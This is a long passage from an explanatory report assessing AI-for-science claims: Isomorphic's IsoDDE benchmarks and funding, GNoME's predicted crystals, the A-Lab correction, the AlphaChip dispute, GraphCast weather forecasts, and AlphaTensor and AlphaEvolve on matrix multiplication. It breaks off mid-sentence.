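| Runs N' Poses, least familiar group | Ligands placed correctly | 50% | AlphaFold 3: 23.3% |
| FoldBench, proteins with ligands | Correct predictions | 76.0% | AlphaFold 3: 64.9% |
| FoldBench, antibodies with their targets | Correct predictions | 75.6% | AlphaFold 3: 47.9% |
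| 334 new antibody complexes | High-quality predictions | 39% | AlphaFold 3: 17%; Boltz-2: 2% |
| FEP+ 4, affinity | Correlation | 0.85 | Physics-based method: 0.78 |
| OpenFE, affinity | Correlation | 0.73 | Physics-based method: 0.72 |
| CASP16, affinity | Correlation | 0.75 | Next best: 0.65 |
| Finding pockets | Precision-recall score, from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | P2Rank: 0.51 |
| Finding hidden pockets | Same score | 0.17 | P2Rank: 0.10 |

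The structure results are the most impressive. IsoDDE doubled AlphaFold 3's success rate on the unfamiliar complexes where AlphaFold 3 was weak, though it still failed on half of them. Mohammed AlQuraishi singled out this result in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’*, a reprint of a *Nature* article. He is building open versions of AlphaFold, so he competes with Isomorphic in a sense and had no obvious reason to flatter it. He called the system "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4" but added that "we know nothing of the details".

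IsoDDE's predictions for antibodies, the large proteins behind many modern drugs, improved a lot with extra computing. When Isomorphic ran the model from 1,000 different random starting points for each complex, the share of high-quality predictions rose from 39 to 59 per cent. Hidden pockets remained difficult, with a score of only 0.17. The report gives the example of the protein cereblon, where IsoDDE used the sequence alone to find both the well-known pocket that binds thalidomide and a recently discovered hidden one. Isomorphic chose this example after other scientists had published the answer, so it shows that the system can find a hidden pocket, but not how often it does.

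### Whether IsoDDE beat physics at predicting affinity

Isomorphic says in its announcement that IsoDDE predicts binding affinities with accuracies that "exceed gold-standard physics-based methods". It is referring to free-energy perturbation (FEP), which simulates one molecule turning gradually into another, once in the protein's pocket and once in water, to calculate which molecule binds more tightly. Each FEP prediction takes many hours on a graphics processor, and an expert has to set it up with a good structure of the complex, whereas IsoDDE doesn't need a measured structure.

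In the table, a correlation of 0 means no relationship between predicted and measured affinities, and 1 means a perfect straight line. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that the predictions account for. On FEP+ 4 this is 72 per cent for IsoDDE and 61 per cent for FEP, a useful improvement. On OpenFE it is 53 against 52 per cent, effectively a tie. IsoDDE was well ahead on the CASP16 targets, but Isomorphic published that score more than a year after the answers had come out, so it lacked the safeguard of blind testing that had made AlphaFold 2's result at CASP14 so convincing.

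A Stanford study gives a further reason for caution. In *STORM*, Pandit, Koodli and colleagues (2026) built an affinity predictor that uses no three-dimensional structures. Its 15 small neural networks, with about 20 million weights in total, take simple descriptions of the molecule and labels for the protein, such as its family, and learn from 1.7 million published measurements. In effect, the program estimates how tightly a molecule binds from how tightly similar molecules bound to the same or related proteins.

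This simple program did about as well as Boltz-2 on FEP+ 4, OpenFE and the CASP16 targets and better on a set of newer measurements, and it ran over 100,000 times faster. A good score on these tests doesn't prove that a model has captured the physics of binding, because a program with no information about the molecules' shapes can get one too. For FEP+ 4 and OpenFE, Pandit and colleagues had removed from the training data proteins at least 90 per cent identical to the test proteins, but more distant relatives remained.

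IsoDDE scored higher than Boltz-2 and, according to Clinical Laboratory International, did equally well on molecules whether they were more or less similar to familiar ones. This is evidence that it doesn't merely recall similar molecules. Isomorphic gives a cutoff date for its training data but doesn't say what the data were. Pandit and colleagues concluded that nobody can fairly compare IsoDDE's results with those of other methods, because its lead might come from better data.

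### What outsiders cannot check

Isomorphic has not released IsoDDE's code or weights, offers no public website for it, and has shared little about its design. Jaderberg said that the company's models are "profoundly different" from other efforts and that it had no plans to reveal how they work. Other scientists therefore cannot run IsoDDE on their own proteins, choose a harder test, or look for blind spots like the one researchers found in KataGo by attacking a copy of it.

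Outside experts also disagree about the source of its accuracy. Diego del Alamo of the drug company Takeda pointed out that Isomorphic had tried hard to get access to drug companies' private structures. Jaderberg said the separate versions for partners use different data from the version in the report, and a colleague described the company's data as a mix of public, synthetic and licensed material. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubted that private data had been essential, because his own team was making large gains with public data.

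One way to settle this would be to match IsoDDE using public data alone. Aureka AI Research's *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) announced in July that its free model, OpenDDE, had reached "IsoDDE-level" accuracy. The evidence is narrower than that claim, since the detailed results concern antibodies, where OpenDDE scored 70.0 per cent on FoldBench to IsoDDE's 75.6. The paper acknowledges a remaining gap, and OpenDDE does not yet predict affinity. Still, it came close to one of IsoDDE's best results within five months, which supports Corso's view for antibodies.

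AlphaGo played in public, and CASP tested AlphaFold 2 blind before DeepMind released the model's code. Isomorphic chose the tests for IsoDDE, ran them and reported the scores itself. A company has good commercial reasons to do this, and its partners can judge the molecules for themselves, but the public has much weaker grounds for believing the claims than it had for AlphaFold 2.

### Partners and payments

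In January 2024, Isomorphic announced its first two partnerships, with Eli Lilly and Novartis, which it described as potentially worth "nearly $3 billion" (Isomorphic Labs, 2024). Headlines about drug deals often use such totals, which add the payment on signing to everything the company would receive if all the projects succeeded.

| Partner | Announced | Paid upfront | Conditional payments | Work covered |
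|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lilly | January 2024 | $45 million | Up to $1.7 billion, plus royalties | Small molecules for several targets |
| Novartis | January 2024, expanded February 2025 | $37.5 million | Up to $1.2 billion, plus royalties | Small molecules, at first for three targets |
| Johnson & Johnson | January 2026 | No figure reported | No figure reported | Several targets and several types of drug |
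| MSD | November 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed, plus royalties | Small molecules for one cancer target |

The conditional amounts for the first two deals come from Fortune (2024). The upfront payments add up to $82.5 million, less than 3 per cent of the advertised total. Isomorphic would get the rest as projects reached agreed milestones in research, trials, approval and sales, but most drug projects end well before sales.

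In one of its later deals, Isomorphic does the prediction and design while Johnson & Johnson carries out the experiments, according to Pharma Focus Europe's *Isomorphic Labs Enters Research Collaboration with Johnson & Johnson* (2026). In another, MSD, known as Merck in the United States, will supply data for the design engine and handle animal tests, human trials, manufacturing and sales, according to Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026). Isomorphic can share the development costs in return for higher royalties.

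Novartis expanded its deal after a year, and this is some of the better evidence that IsoDDE or its predecessors are useful, because Novartis's chemists had seen the designs. However, the evidence concerns only early research, and the expansion may have cost Novartis very little upfront.

### $7.7 billion from investors

Investors have given Isomorphic far more than its partners have paid it upfront.

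| Date | Amount | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $600 million | Thrive Capital |
| May 2026 | $2.1 billion | Thrive Capital |
| November 2026 | $5 billion | Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital |

Alphabet and two investment funds it owns, GV and CapitalG, took part in both rounds of 2026. The other investors include the Emirati fund MGX, Singapore's Temasek and the British government's Sovereign AI Fund. Jensen's *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (2026) describes the two rounds as the largest in biotechnology that year and notes that the second came during a wider sell-off of technology shares. pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026) puts the company's estimated value at $50 billion. Isomorphic declined to disclose a valuation, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach*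 (2026).

The known upfront payments from partners come to about 1 per cent of the $7.7 billion. Investors may have seen confidential laboratory results, and some probably expect IsoDDE to become valuable even if the first drugs fail. But it is hard to imagine a company with no drug in trials raising billions from outside Alphabet without AlphaFold, the Nobel Prize and Hassabis's name.

### When the first trial will start

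At Davos in January 2025, Hassabis said he hoped to have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. No trial began that year, and AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026) reports that Isomorphic moved its goal to the end of 2026. *Isomorphic Labs IsoDDE drug design engine doubles AlphaFold 3 accuracy* (2026) attributed the new date to Hassabis that February.

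On 17 November 2026, pharmaphorum reported that Isomorphic Labs had yet to move any candidate into trials, contrary to what some articles had implied in June. In the press release for its May funding round, Isomorphic Labs (2026) had written of moving its programmes "towards the clinic". In its 17 November announcement, the company mentioned "positive preclinical results" in cancer and immunology, "setting the stage for clinical entry", but gave no date for starting trials (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

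By early December 2026, Isomorphic had less than a month left to meet its second target. It had not announced an application to test a new drug in people. Regulators need time to review such an application (30 days in the United States), so a trial could start by the end of the year only if Isomorphic had already applied or did so almost immediately.

A year's delay is common in drug development and is little evidence of the quality of the molecules. The company's claims, however, have gone further than its progress. In May, Hassabis said that "we have shown our approach is fundamentally sound", and Jaderberg said that the engine "works". Both statements may be true of designing molecules that do well in the laboratory, but neither man had any results from patients.

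### An AI-designed drug with trial results

Insilico Medicine, founded in 2014, has taken an AI-designed drug much further. It used AI to identify the protein TNIK as a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years, and then to help design a molecule that blocks the protein. The company gave the molecule, now called rentosertib, to its first human volunteers in November 2021, the same month Alphabet announced Isomorphic.

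In June 2025, *Nature Medicine* published the results of a phase 2a trial in which doctors in China randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects were about as common with the lowest dose as with the placebo, and somewhat more common with the higher doses. The amount of air patients could force out of their lungs rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the 17 on the placebo.

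That is an encouraging result from a very small trial. The two groups' margins of error overlapped, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years, so only a larger trial can show whether rentosertib works. Early in 2026, *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds* noted that the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved any drug discovered by AI. Insilico took more than three and a half years to go from its first volunteer to these published results. If Isomorphic's first drug entered trials at the start of 2027 and took as long, comparable results would be published in the second half of 2030.

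## Disputed announcements in materials science and chip design

On 29 November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its program GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) had found 2.2 million new crystals. *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) described this as "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". Within months, chemists disputed that the crystals were new, or that they could even be called materials. Google's earlier claim that a program could lay out computer chips better than engineers had already led to a firing, a lawsuit and an investigation by *Nature*. Neither field had a blind test like CASP, which had settled how accurate AlphaFold was even while people argued over the word "solved".

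### When a crystal counts as stable

A crystal is stable if its atoms could not lower their energy by regrouping into other substances. Suppose the elements A and B form one known compound, AB, with an energy 600 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom below that of the separate elements. The atoms of a proposed compound, A₃B, could instead form a mixture with half of them in AB and half in pure A, which has an average energy of (−600 + 0) / 2 = −300 meV per atom. A₃B counts as stable if its calculated energy is lower than that, for example −320, but at −280 it should eventually break up into the mixture.

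On a graph of energy against composition, the lowest-energy compounds and the straight lines between them form the convex hull. The A₃B compound with an energy of −280 meV is 20 meV above the hull.

A stable crystal can lose that status when another crystal is discovered. If someone later finds A₂B with an energy of −440, a mixture with three quarters of its atoms in A₂B and one quarter in pure A averages −330, so the A₃B at −320 is now 10 meV above the hull. This is why GNoME has two totals. Its 2.2 million crystals are below the hull known before the project, but many of them compete with one another, and about 381,000 are on the new hull that takes them all into account.

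Being on the hull is only a guide to whether a crystal can exist. Diamond lasts almost indefinitely despite having a higher energy than graphite, and some crystals on the hull may be impossible to make. The calculations also assume absolute zero, but chemists make most of these compounds in furnaces.

### A network and a physics program in a loop

In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant, Batzner and colleagues describe two ways of generating candidate crystals. In the first, they took known crystals and swapped some or all of the atoms of one element for another, which produced over a billion candidates. In the second, they started from chemical formulas alone and tried 100 random arrangements of atoms for each promising formula.

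A neural network then estimated each candidate's energy. It treats the atoms as points, links any two that are less than 4 Å apart, and passes information along the links several times before estimating the energy of the whole crystal. The best candidates went on to density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate method for calculating a crystal's energy from the behaviour of its electrons. DFT is far slower than the network but more reliable.

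The team first trained the network on about 69,000 materials from the Materials Project, a public database. After each round, it added the new DFT results to the training data and retrained the network. Over six rounds, the share of the network's chosen structures that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6 per cent to over 80 per cent. When the network worked from chemical formulas alone, the share rose from under 3 per cent to 33 per cent. Its average error fell from 21 to 11 meV per atom, measured against DFT calculations rather than laboratory measurements.

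Crystals suited Hassabis's three conditions better than proteins had, because density functional theory (DFT) provided a simulator that could generate as much training data as Google would pay for. But the loop scored crystals only on energy, not on whether they were useful, easy to make or unlike the known ones.

### What the 736 matches and the 800 years measured

To check their results, Merchant and colleagues recalculated many of the energies with a more accurate version of DFT, and 84 per cent of the two- and three-element crystals remained stable. They also found that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures, so some of GNoME's new crystals certainly exist. But these are 0.2 per cent of the list, and the matches don't show what share of the rest anyone could make, because chemists seldom publish their failures.

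The 800 years seem to come from dividing 2.2 million by 2,800, which gives 786. Merchant and Cubuk write that computational methods had found 28,000 stable materials over the previous decade, or 2,800 a year. But those 28,000 were on the hull when the team counted them, so the fair comparison is with GNoME's 381,000, which gives about 136 years. The "knowledge" in both estimates is a list of calculated structures.

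### The chemists' objections

Cheetham and Seshadri, two materials chemists in Santa Barbara, reviewed part of the list by hand. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), they found "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful at once.

More than 18,000 of the entries were obviously impractical because they contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that exist only in tiny quantities. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium. Including these entries was careless, but they make up under 5 per cent of the list, and a one-line filter would remove them.

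Cheetham and Seshadri's objection about atomic disorder affects many more entries. One predicted crystal has terbium and samarium atoms in separate, fixed positions. The two elements have the same charge here and nearly the same size, so in a furnace they would almost certainly mix at random, forming a variant of a structure known since 1960. DFT calculations require a definite atom in every position, so each ordered arrangement counts as a separate crystal, usually with less symmetry than the real, mixed compound. Cheetham and Seshadri found the effect across the whole list. Its four most common symmetry types, which cover about a third of the entries, all lack a centre of symmetry. Among measured crystals, only one such type is in the top 24, and it accounts for 1 per cent.

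Cheetham and Seshadri also drew ten entries at random and found a known structure corresponding to each. Merchant and colleagues had claimed 45,500 new structural patterns, which would be about 12 per cent of the list if each appeared once. At that rate, a random sample of ten would include none of them 28 per cent of the time. The sample therefore shows that strikingly new structures are a minority, as GNoME's own figures also suggest, but it is too small to show that there are none. Cheetham and Seshadri expected that there were some, and thought the underlying method sound.

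404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'* quoted Google's reply: "We stand by all claims made in Google DeepMind's GNoME paper." The company added that it had deliberately reused known structures with different elements. That is a fair defence of the method, but it fits poorly with the paper's claim that many of the crystals had "escaped previous human chemical intuition". Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, was harsher than the Santa Barbara pair and pointed to H₂O₁₁, a GNoME prediction that he thought most schoolchildren would recognise as wrong.

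Neither side has retracted anything, and nobody has tested a random sample of GNoME's list in a laboratory. The closest test covered other databases that rely on the same kind of calculation. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 predicted three-element compounds by melting the ingredients together with an electric arc. Eight formed the predicted structure or a close variant, and three of those eight had never been reported before. Many of the failures support the objection about disorder, since a separate program had judged 14 of the 34 more likely than not to be disordered, and none of those 14 formed as predicted. Of the 31 compounds listed in more than one database, 14 were below the hull in one and above it in another.

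Choosing targets well makes a large difference. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite an earlier team that kept to one well-understood chemical family and made 15 of 16 predicted compounds, and another that tried 15 sulfides and selenides and made none. Looking back at their own 34 targets, they found that three simple filters would have kept 11, including all eight successes. They chose the filters after seeing the results, so the filters still need to be tested on new compounds. If they work there too, removing most of the entries from a list like GNoME's would make it much more useful.

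### The A-Lab

On the day of the GNoME announcement, *Nature* also published a paper from the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley. DeepMind promoted the paper as evidence that robots could make AI-predicted materials, and two of its authors, Merchant and Cubuk, had led the work on GNoME. But the A-Lab was a separate project that took its targets from the Materials Project and used DeepMind's data as a cross-check. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that Cheetham and Seshadri's criticisms don't apply to the A-Lab.

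The robots mix powders, heat them and take an X-ray diffraction pattern of the product, a set of peaks whose positions and heights depend on how the atoms are arranged. Software analyzes the pattern to determine whether the target compound has formed and, if it hasn't, generates another recipe. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), the Berkeley team reported making 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

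Palgrave, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their students examined the patterns one at a time. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), they concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They found at least one of four errors in 35 of the 36 products that the original paper had classed as full successes.

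| Error | Products affected |
|---|---|
| The model fits the X-ray data very badly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence that the atoms are in the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| Chemists had already reported the compound | 3 |

One of the 36 products was Mg₃NiO₄, in which magnesium and nickel atoms were supposed to occupy ordered positions. That order would add an X-ray diffraction peak at about 21 degrees, but the pattern had no such peak. The spacing of the atoms also fitted a random mixture. The repeating unit is 4.214 Å wide in magnesium oxide and 4.1718 Å in nickel oxide, so a three-to-one mixture should measure 4.2035 Å, the weighted average. The A-Lab's product measured 4.2031 Å. Chemists have studied such mixtures for years. Five other products were variants of Naples yellow, a pigment that the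 ancient Egyptians used.

In a 2026 *Author Correction* in *Nature*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues wrote that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They had reanalysed the patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and marked the other four inconclusive. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The corrected paper, now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, reports 36 successes from 57 targets and counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success.

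The two sides now disagree less than they might seem to. The critics' most frequent complaint was that the A-Lab had made known, disordered compounds, and under the corrected definitions such a product can count as a success without being new. The team has dropped the claim of novelty, which had attracted the headlines, but still claims that a robot can plan and carry out syntheses and usually recognise the result. The reviewed reanalysis supports this remaining claim. The laboratory still runs at night, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026), and its director, Gerbrand Ceder, says the team wants better materials and is also interested in whether an AI can act like a scientist.

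### Laying out a chip as a game

The chip design work began at Google Brain and came to DeepMind only when the two merged in April 2023. Google named it AlphaChip in September 2024, two years into the dispute, matching the names AlphaGo and AlphaFold.

Designers divide a processor into blocks. Each block has a number of large components called macros, mostly memory, and huge numbers of tiny logic cells. Engineers decide where the macros go, a job that can take weeks, and software then places the cells and routes the wires. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, which *Nature* published in June 2021, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues treated macro placement as a game for reinforcement learning. The program puts one macro at a time on a grid. After the last one, a simpler method places the cells in clusters, and the program receives its only reward:

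reward = −(wire length) − λ × congestion − γ × density

Congestion measures how many wires need the same space, density measures how tightly the components are packed, and λ and γ are the weights given to each. The estimated wire length for each group of connected components is the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle that contains them, so components at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4) count as 3 + 4 = 7. The qualities that customers care about, such as speed and power use, become clear only after much more processing, so the program learns from these substitute measures.

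The team first trained the network on 20 blocks from Google's own TPU chips so that it could apply what it had learned to new blocks. The team reported that in under six hours the program produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts. Google was using the method for its next TPU, but the blocks were trade secrets, so nobody outside the company could repeat the comparison.

### From an internal dispute to *Nature*

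The first serious challenge came from inside Google. Satrajit Chatterjee, an engineer there, and several colleagues compared the program with other methods and wrote a paper arguing that it was not clearly better. Google declined to publish the paper and dismissed Chatterjee in March 2022, saying it had cause. He sued and alleged that "fraudulent" claims about chip layout were tied to efforts to sell the software, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023). The lawsuit doesn't show whether the program works.

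Google released part of the code in 2022. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the missing parts and published their tests in March 2023 as *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. Google's method generally did worse than a commercial program. It also often lost to simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout, keeps the improvements, and accepts some bad changes early on to avoid getting stuck.

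They also found that Google's code began with a rough placement from a commercial design tool, which the *Nature* paper had not disclosed. If that placement was already good, the tool might account for part of the results. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, combined these findings with the internal Google study in *The False Dawn* (2023). He concluded that the *Nature* paper's claims did not hold up and that it omitted information readers needed to judge its comparisons.

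In September 2023 *Nature* attached a warning to the paper and began an investigation. It also withdrew a favourable commentary that Kahng had written in 2021, before his own tests changed his mind. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice-president of Google DeepMind, said the company had thoroughly vetted the paper and stood by it. A year later the journal ended its investigation without retracting the paper and published an addendum by the authors. Google also released a network pre-trained on TPU blocks.

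The addendum included a test meant to show that the commercial starting placement made little difference. A reader commenting on an article by Halper in *Communications of the ACM* objected that the test used only one case, which was not in the original paper. The reader welcomed the trained network but asked why Google had still not published results on public benchmarks.

### The rebuttal and where it leaves AlphaChip

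Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean answered their critics in November 2024 with *That Chip Has Sailed*. They mainly objected that the San Diego group had not tested the published method. They said the group had skipped the training on earlier blocks, used about a twentieth as many machines to gather experience and half as many GPUs, and stopped before the program had finished learning. They also noted that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software.

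The point about training on earlier blocks is strong because learning from experience was the paper's central idea. The San Diego group had acknowledged that it had no way "to replicate the pre-training described in the Nature paper". But Google had withheld what the group needed, and in its notes on the released code it had reported that, on one test design, results without that training were comparable or better. DeepMind answered similar complaints about AlphaZero's first match against Stockfish by holding another match under better conditions, but Google has not done the equivalent here.

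Google's best evidence is that it has kept using AlphaChip. Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* lists Google's Axion processors as well as its TPUs among the chips designed with it. According to the rebuttal, AlphaChip laid out 25 blocks of the Trillium TPU, with wires 6.2 per cent shorter than in the engineers' versions. A company that spends billions on chips has little reason to use bad layouts to win an argument, so AlphaChip is probably useful at Google, with Google's data and computers. Continued use doesn't establish that reinforcement learning beats simulated annealing or the best commercial software given equal effort, and the field still has no agreed answer on that.

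### Weather forecasts, which anyone can check

Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a weather program, two weeks before GNoME. Its claim was just as bold as GNoME's, but outsiders accepted it far more readily. In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023), Lam and colleagues reported that GraphCast beat the main forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), widely considered the best in the world, on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures.

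GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, at about a million points around the globe, and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then uses its own prediction as input, and repeating this for 40 steps produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one TPU. It learned from about four decades of past weather that ECMWF had reconstructed and released for free, much as AlphaFold learned from a public archive of proteins.

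Outsiders could check DeepMind's weather forecasts more easily than its claims about crystals or chip design. A forecast can be checked within days, and meteorologists already scored forecasts daily by methods agreed decades earlier. DeepMind released the trained network, and ECMWF, which had no reason to flatter a competitor, soon ran it on live data and showed the results on its public website beside its own forecasts. An agency that doubted the 90 per cent figure could compare a few months of forecasts with little effort. Checking a crystal can take weeks of laboratory work, and a failed synthesis may only mean that the chemist used the wrong recipe. The evidence that would settle the AlphaChip dispute is inside Google.

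Daily checking also exposed GraphCast's faults. It learned by minimising squared error, which favours averaging over possible outcomes. If a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, the forecast with the lowest expected error puts a storm of half the strength over both. GraphCast's longer forecasts are therefore too smooth, and it tends to underestimate extremes. DeepMind's next program, GenCast (2024), produces many distinct forecasts instead of one average. It beat ECMWF's own set of forecasts on 97 per cent of 1,320 measures.

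Public agencies have since built on the work. ECMWF put its own AI model, with a design related to GraphCast's, into regular service in February 2025. The US weather agency NOAA followed in December 2025 with a version of GraphCast trained further on NOAA's own data. NOAA said that a forecast from the new model used 0.3 per cent of the computing its conventional model needed, and that the new model predicted the tracks of tropical storms better but their strength less well.

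## Algorithms, mathematics and the AI co-scientist

Many mathematical results are even quicker to check than a weather forecast, because a computer can confirm them as soon as they are written down. In October 2022, DeepMind published AlphaTensor, a descendant of AlphaZero that did little besides search for faster ways to multiply matrices. Later systems relied increasingly on general language models. By December 2026, agents built on Gemini 4 had proved one case of a number theory conjecture from 1984.

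### Seven multiplications instead of eight

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Much of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, so even a small speedup is worth having. When a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is multiplied by one with rows (e, f) and (g, h), each of the four entries in the result is a sum of two products. The top right entry, for example, is af + bh. Computing all four entries this way takes eight multiplications.

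In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. He multiplied sums and differences of the entries, then combined the results. He got the top right entry by adding two of his seven products:

a(f − h) + (a + b)h = af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh

This saves nothing on its own, but both products are also part of another entry. Five of the seven products are used in two entries.

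Strassen's method also works when the entries are themselves matrices. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 grid of 2-by-2 blocks, so it needs 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications where the ordinary method needs 64. With repeated nesting, the work of multiplying two N-by-N matrices grows as N^2.81 instead of N^3. Mathematicians call the lowest achievable power the exponent of matrix multiplication.

### AlphaTensor's game for one player

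*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for such algorithms into a game. For 4-by-4 matrices, the board is a block of 16 × 16 × 16 numbers. It starts with a 1 for each of the 64 products in the ordinary method and zeros everywhere else. Each move stands for one multiplication. The player chooses which entries of each matrix to combine and where in the answer to put the product, and the program subtracts the matching pattern from the block. The game ends when only zeros remain, and any finished game gives a correct method. The player loses a point for every move, so a higher score means fewer multiplications.

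AlphaTensor combined a neural network with tree search, as AlphaZero did, but it played without an opponent. It had more than 10^12 possible moves each turn, compared with a few hundred in Go, so it searched only a sample of them. Building a tensor from known moves is much easier than finding the moves that decompose one, so the team also trained the network on 5 million randomly generated tensors with their solutions.

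In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor cut the number of multiplications needed to multiply a 4-by-5 matrix by a 5-by-5 matrix from 80 to 76, but for two 4-by-4 matrices it only matched Strassen's 49. Its best-known result, a 47-multiplication method for the 4-by-4 case, works in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Adding is then the same as subtracting, so more terms cancel than in ordinary arithmetic, where the method gives wrong answers.

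AlphaTensor had also reduced the number of multiplications for 5-by-5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 to 96. Within days, two mathematicians in Linz got it down to 95. Their paper, *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in ℤ₂⁵ˣ⁵ is still not the end of the story* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022), names the 96-step algorithm after the initials of AlphaTensor's 13 authors. They transformed that algorithm until they could remove one multiplication. They did the same with the ordinary 64-step method for 4-by-4 matrices and reached a different solution with 47, without a neural network. The old record may have lasted so long partly because few people had searched this way.

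Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025) that DeepMind had conceded AlphaTensor was "a dead end" outside matrix multiplication. He gives no source, and this is too harsh. Fawzi and colleagues had already applied AlphaTensor to a few related operations, and some of them later adapted it to simplify circuits for quantum computers. But researchers had to restate each new problem in the same mathematical form before the program could work on it.

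AlphaDev, published in June 2023, applied a similar method to sorting. It built short routines one machine instruction at a time and received rewards for correctness and speed. DeepMind reported that the routines sorted five items up to 70 per cent faster, and lists of more than 250,000 items about 1.7 per cent faster. A widely used C++ library adopted them. Shortly afterwards, Dimitris Papailiopoulos of the University of Wisconsin–Madison gave the old code for sorting three items to OpenAI's GPT-4, a general language model, and asked it for improvements. GPT-4 found the same improvement as AlphaDev, though Papailiopoulos had the advantage of knowing that one existed.

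### Language models that propose and tests that decide

Language models often produce wrong answers that sound plausible, but this does less harm if a computer can test every answer. FunSearch, from December 2023, used a language model to propose short programs, then ran and scored them automatically. Its best-known result is a set of 512 points, with no three in a line, in an eight-dimensional grid with three positions in each direction. The previous record was 496.

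AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, extended the idea. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe its loop.

1. The user supplies a working program, which may be very crude, and a test that scores any version of it.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its growing collection, with a few others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt along with their scores.
3. A Gemini model suggests changes to the code. A fast model produces most of the suggestions, and a stronger one occasionally contributes a better one.
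4. The system runs the changed program through the test, starting with easy cases so that it can drop bad ideas early. It adds promising versions to the collection, and the loop begins again.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it changes | One function, up to 20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Suggestions it needs | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to test one program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips at once |

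When the team stopped using the collection and gave the model the same starting program every time, the results were clearly worse. They were also worse when the team used only a small language model.

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent and beat it on about 20 per cent. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 equal spheres so that all touch a central one, one more than the previous record. Davis doubted that mathematicians would find this exciting, since the true maximum could be as high as 868. He also thought the ideas earlier researchers had used to reach 592 seemed more fruitful, and asked how much human effort AlphaEvolve's results had taken. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) partly answers that question, reporting that experts spent many months working out how to set up their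 problems so that AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions.

The test is also AlphaEvolve's main limitation, because the system cannot handle questions that need experiments by hand, as Novikov and colleagues acknowledge. Davis therefore objected to a *Nature* headline that called it a "general-purpose science AI". It is general in the narrower sense that the same system can work on spheres, matrices or data centres once someone has written a test. Others soon copied the design. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open version that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

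### The argument over 48 multiplications

The team gave AlphaEvolve a standard program that searches for matrix multiplication methods by gradual adjustment. AlphaEvolve rewrote the program through 15 successive changes, and the new version found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 48 multiplications. Matej Balog, who had worked on both AlphaEvolve and AlphaTensor, told VentureBeat (*Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*) that the team was surprised to see AlphaEvolve, the more general system, beat AlphaTensor.

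Novikov and colleagues wrote that getting below 49 in this kind of arithmetic had been an open problem for 56 years. A post on a mathematics software forum, MaplePrimes' *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, pointed out that Shmuel Winograd had a method with 48 multiplications in 1968, a year before Strassen's paper, and that Abraham Waksman needed only 46 in 1970. Winograd's trick was

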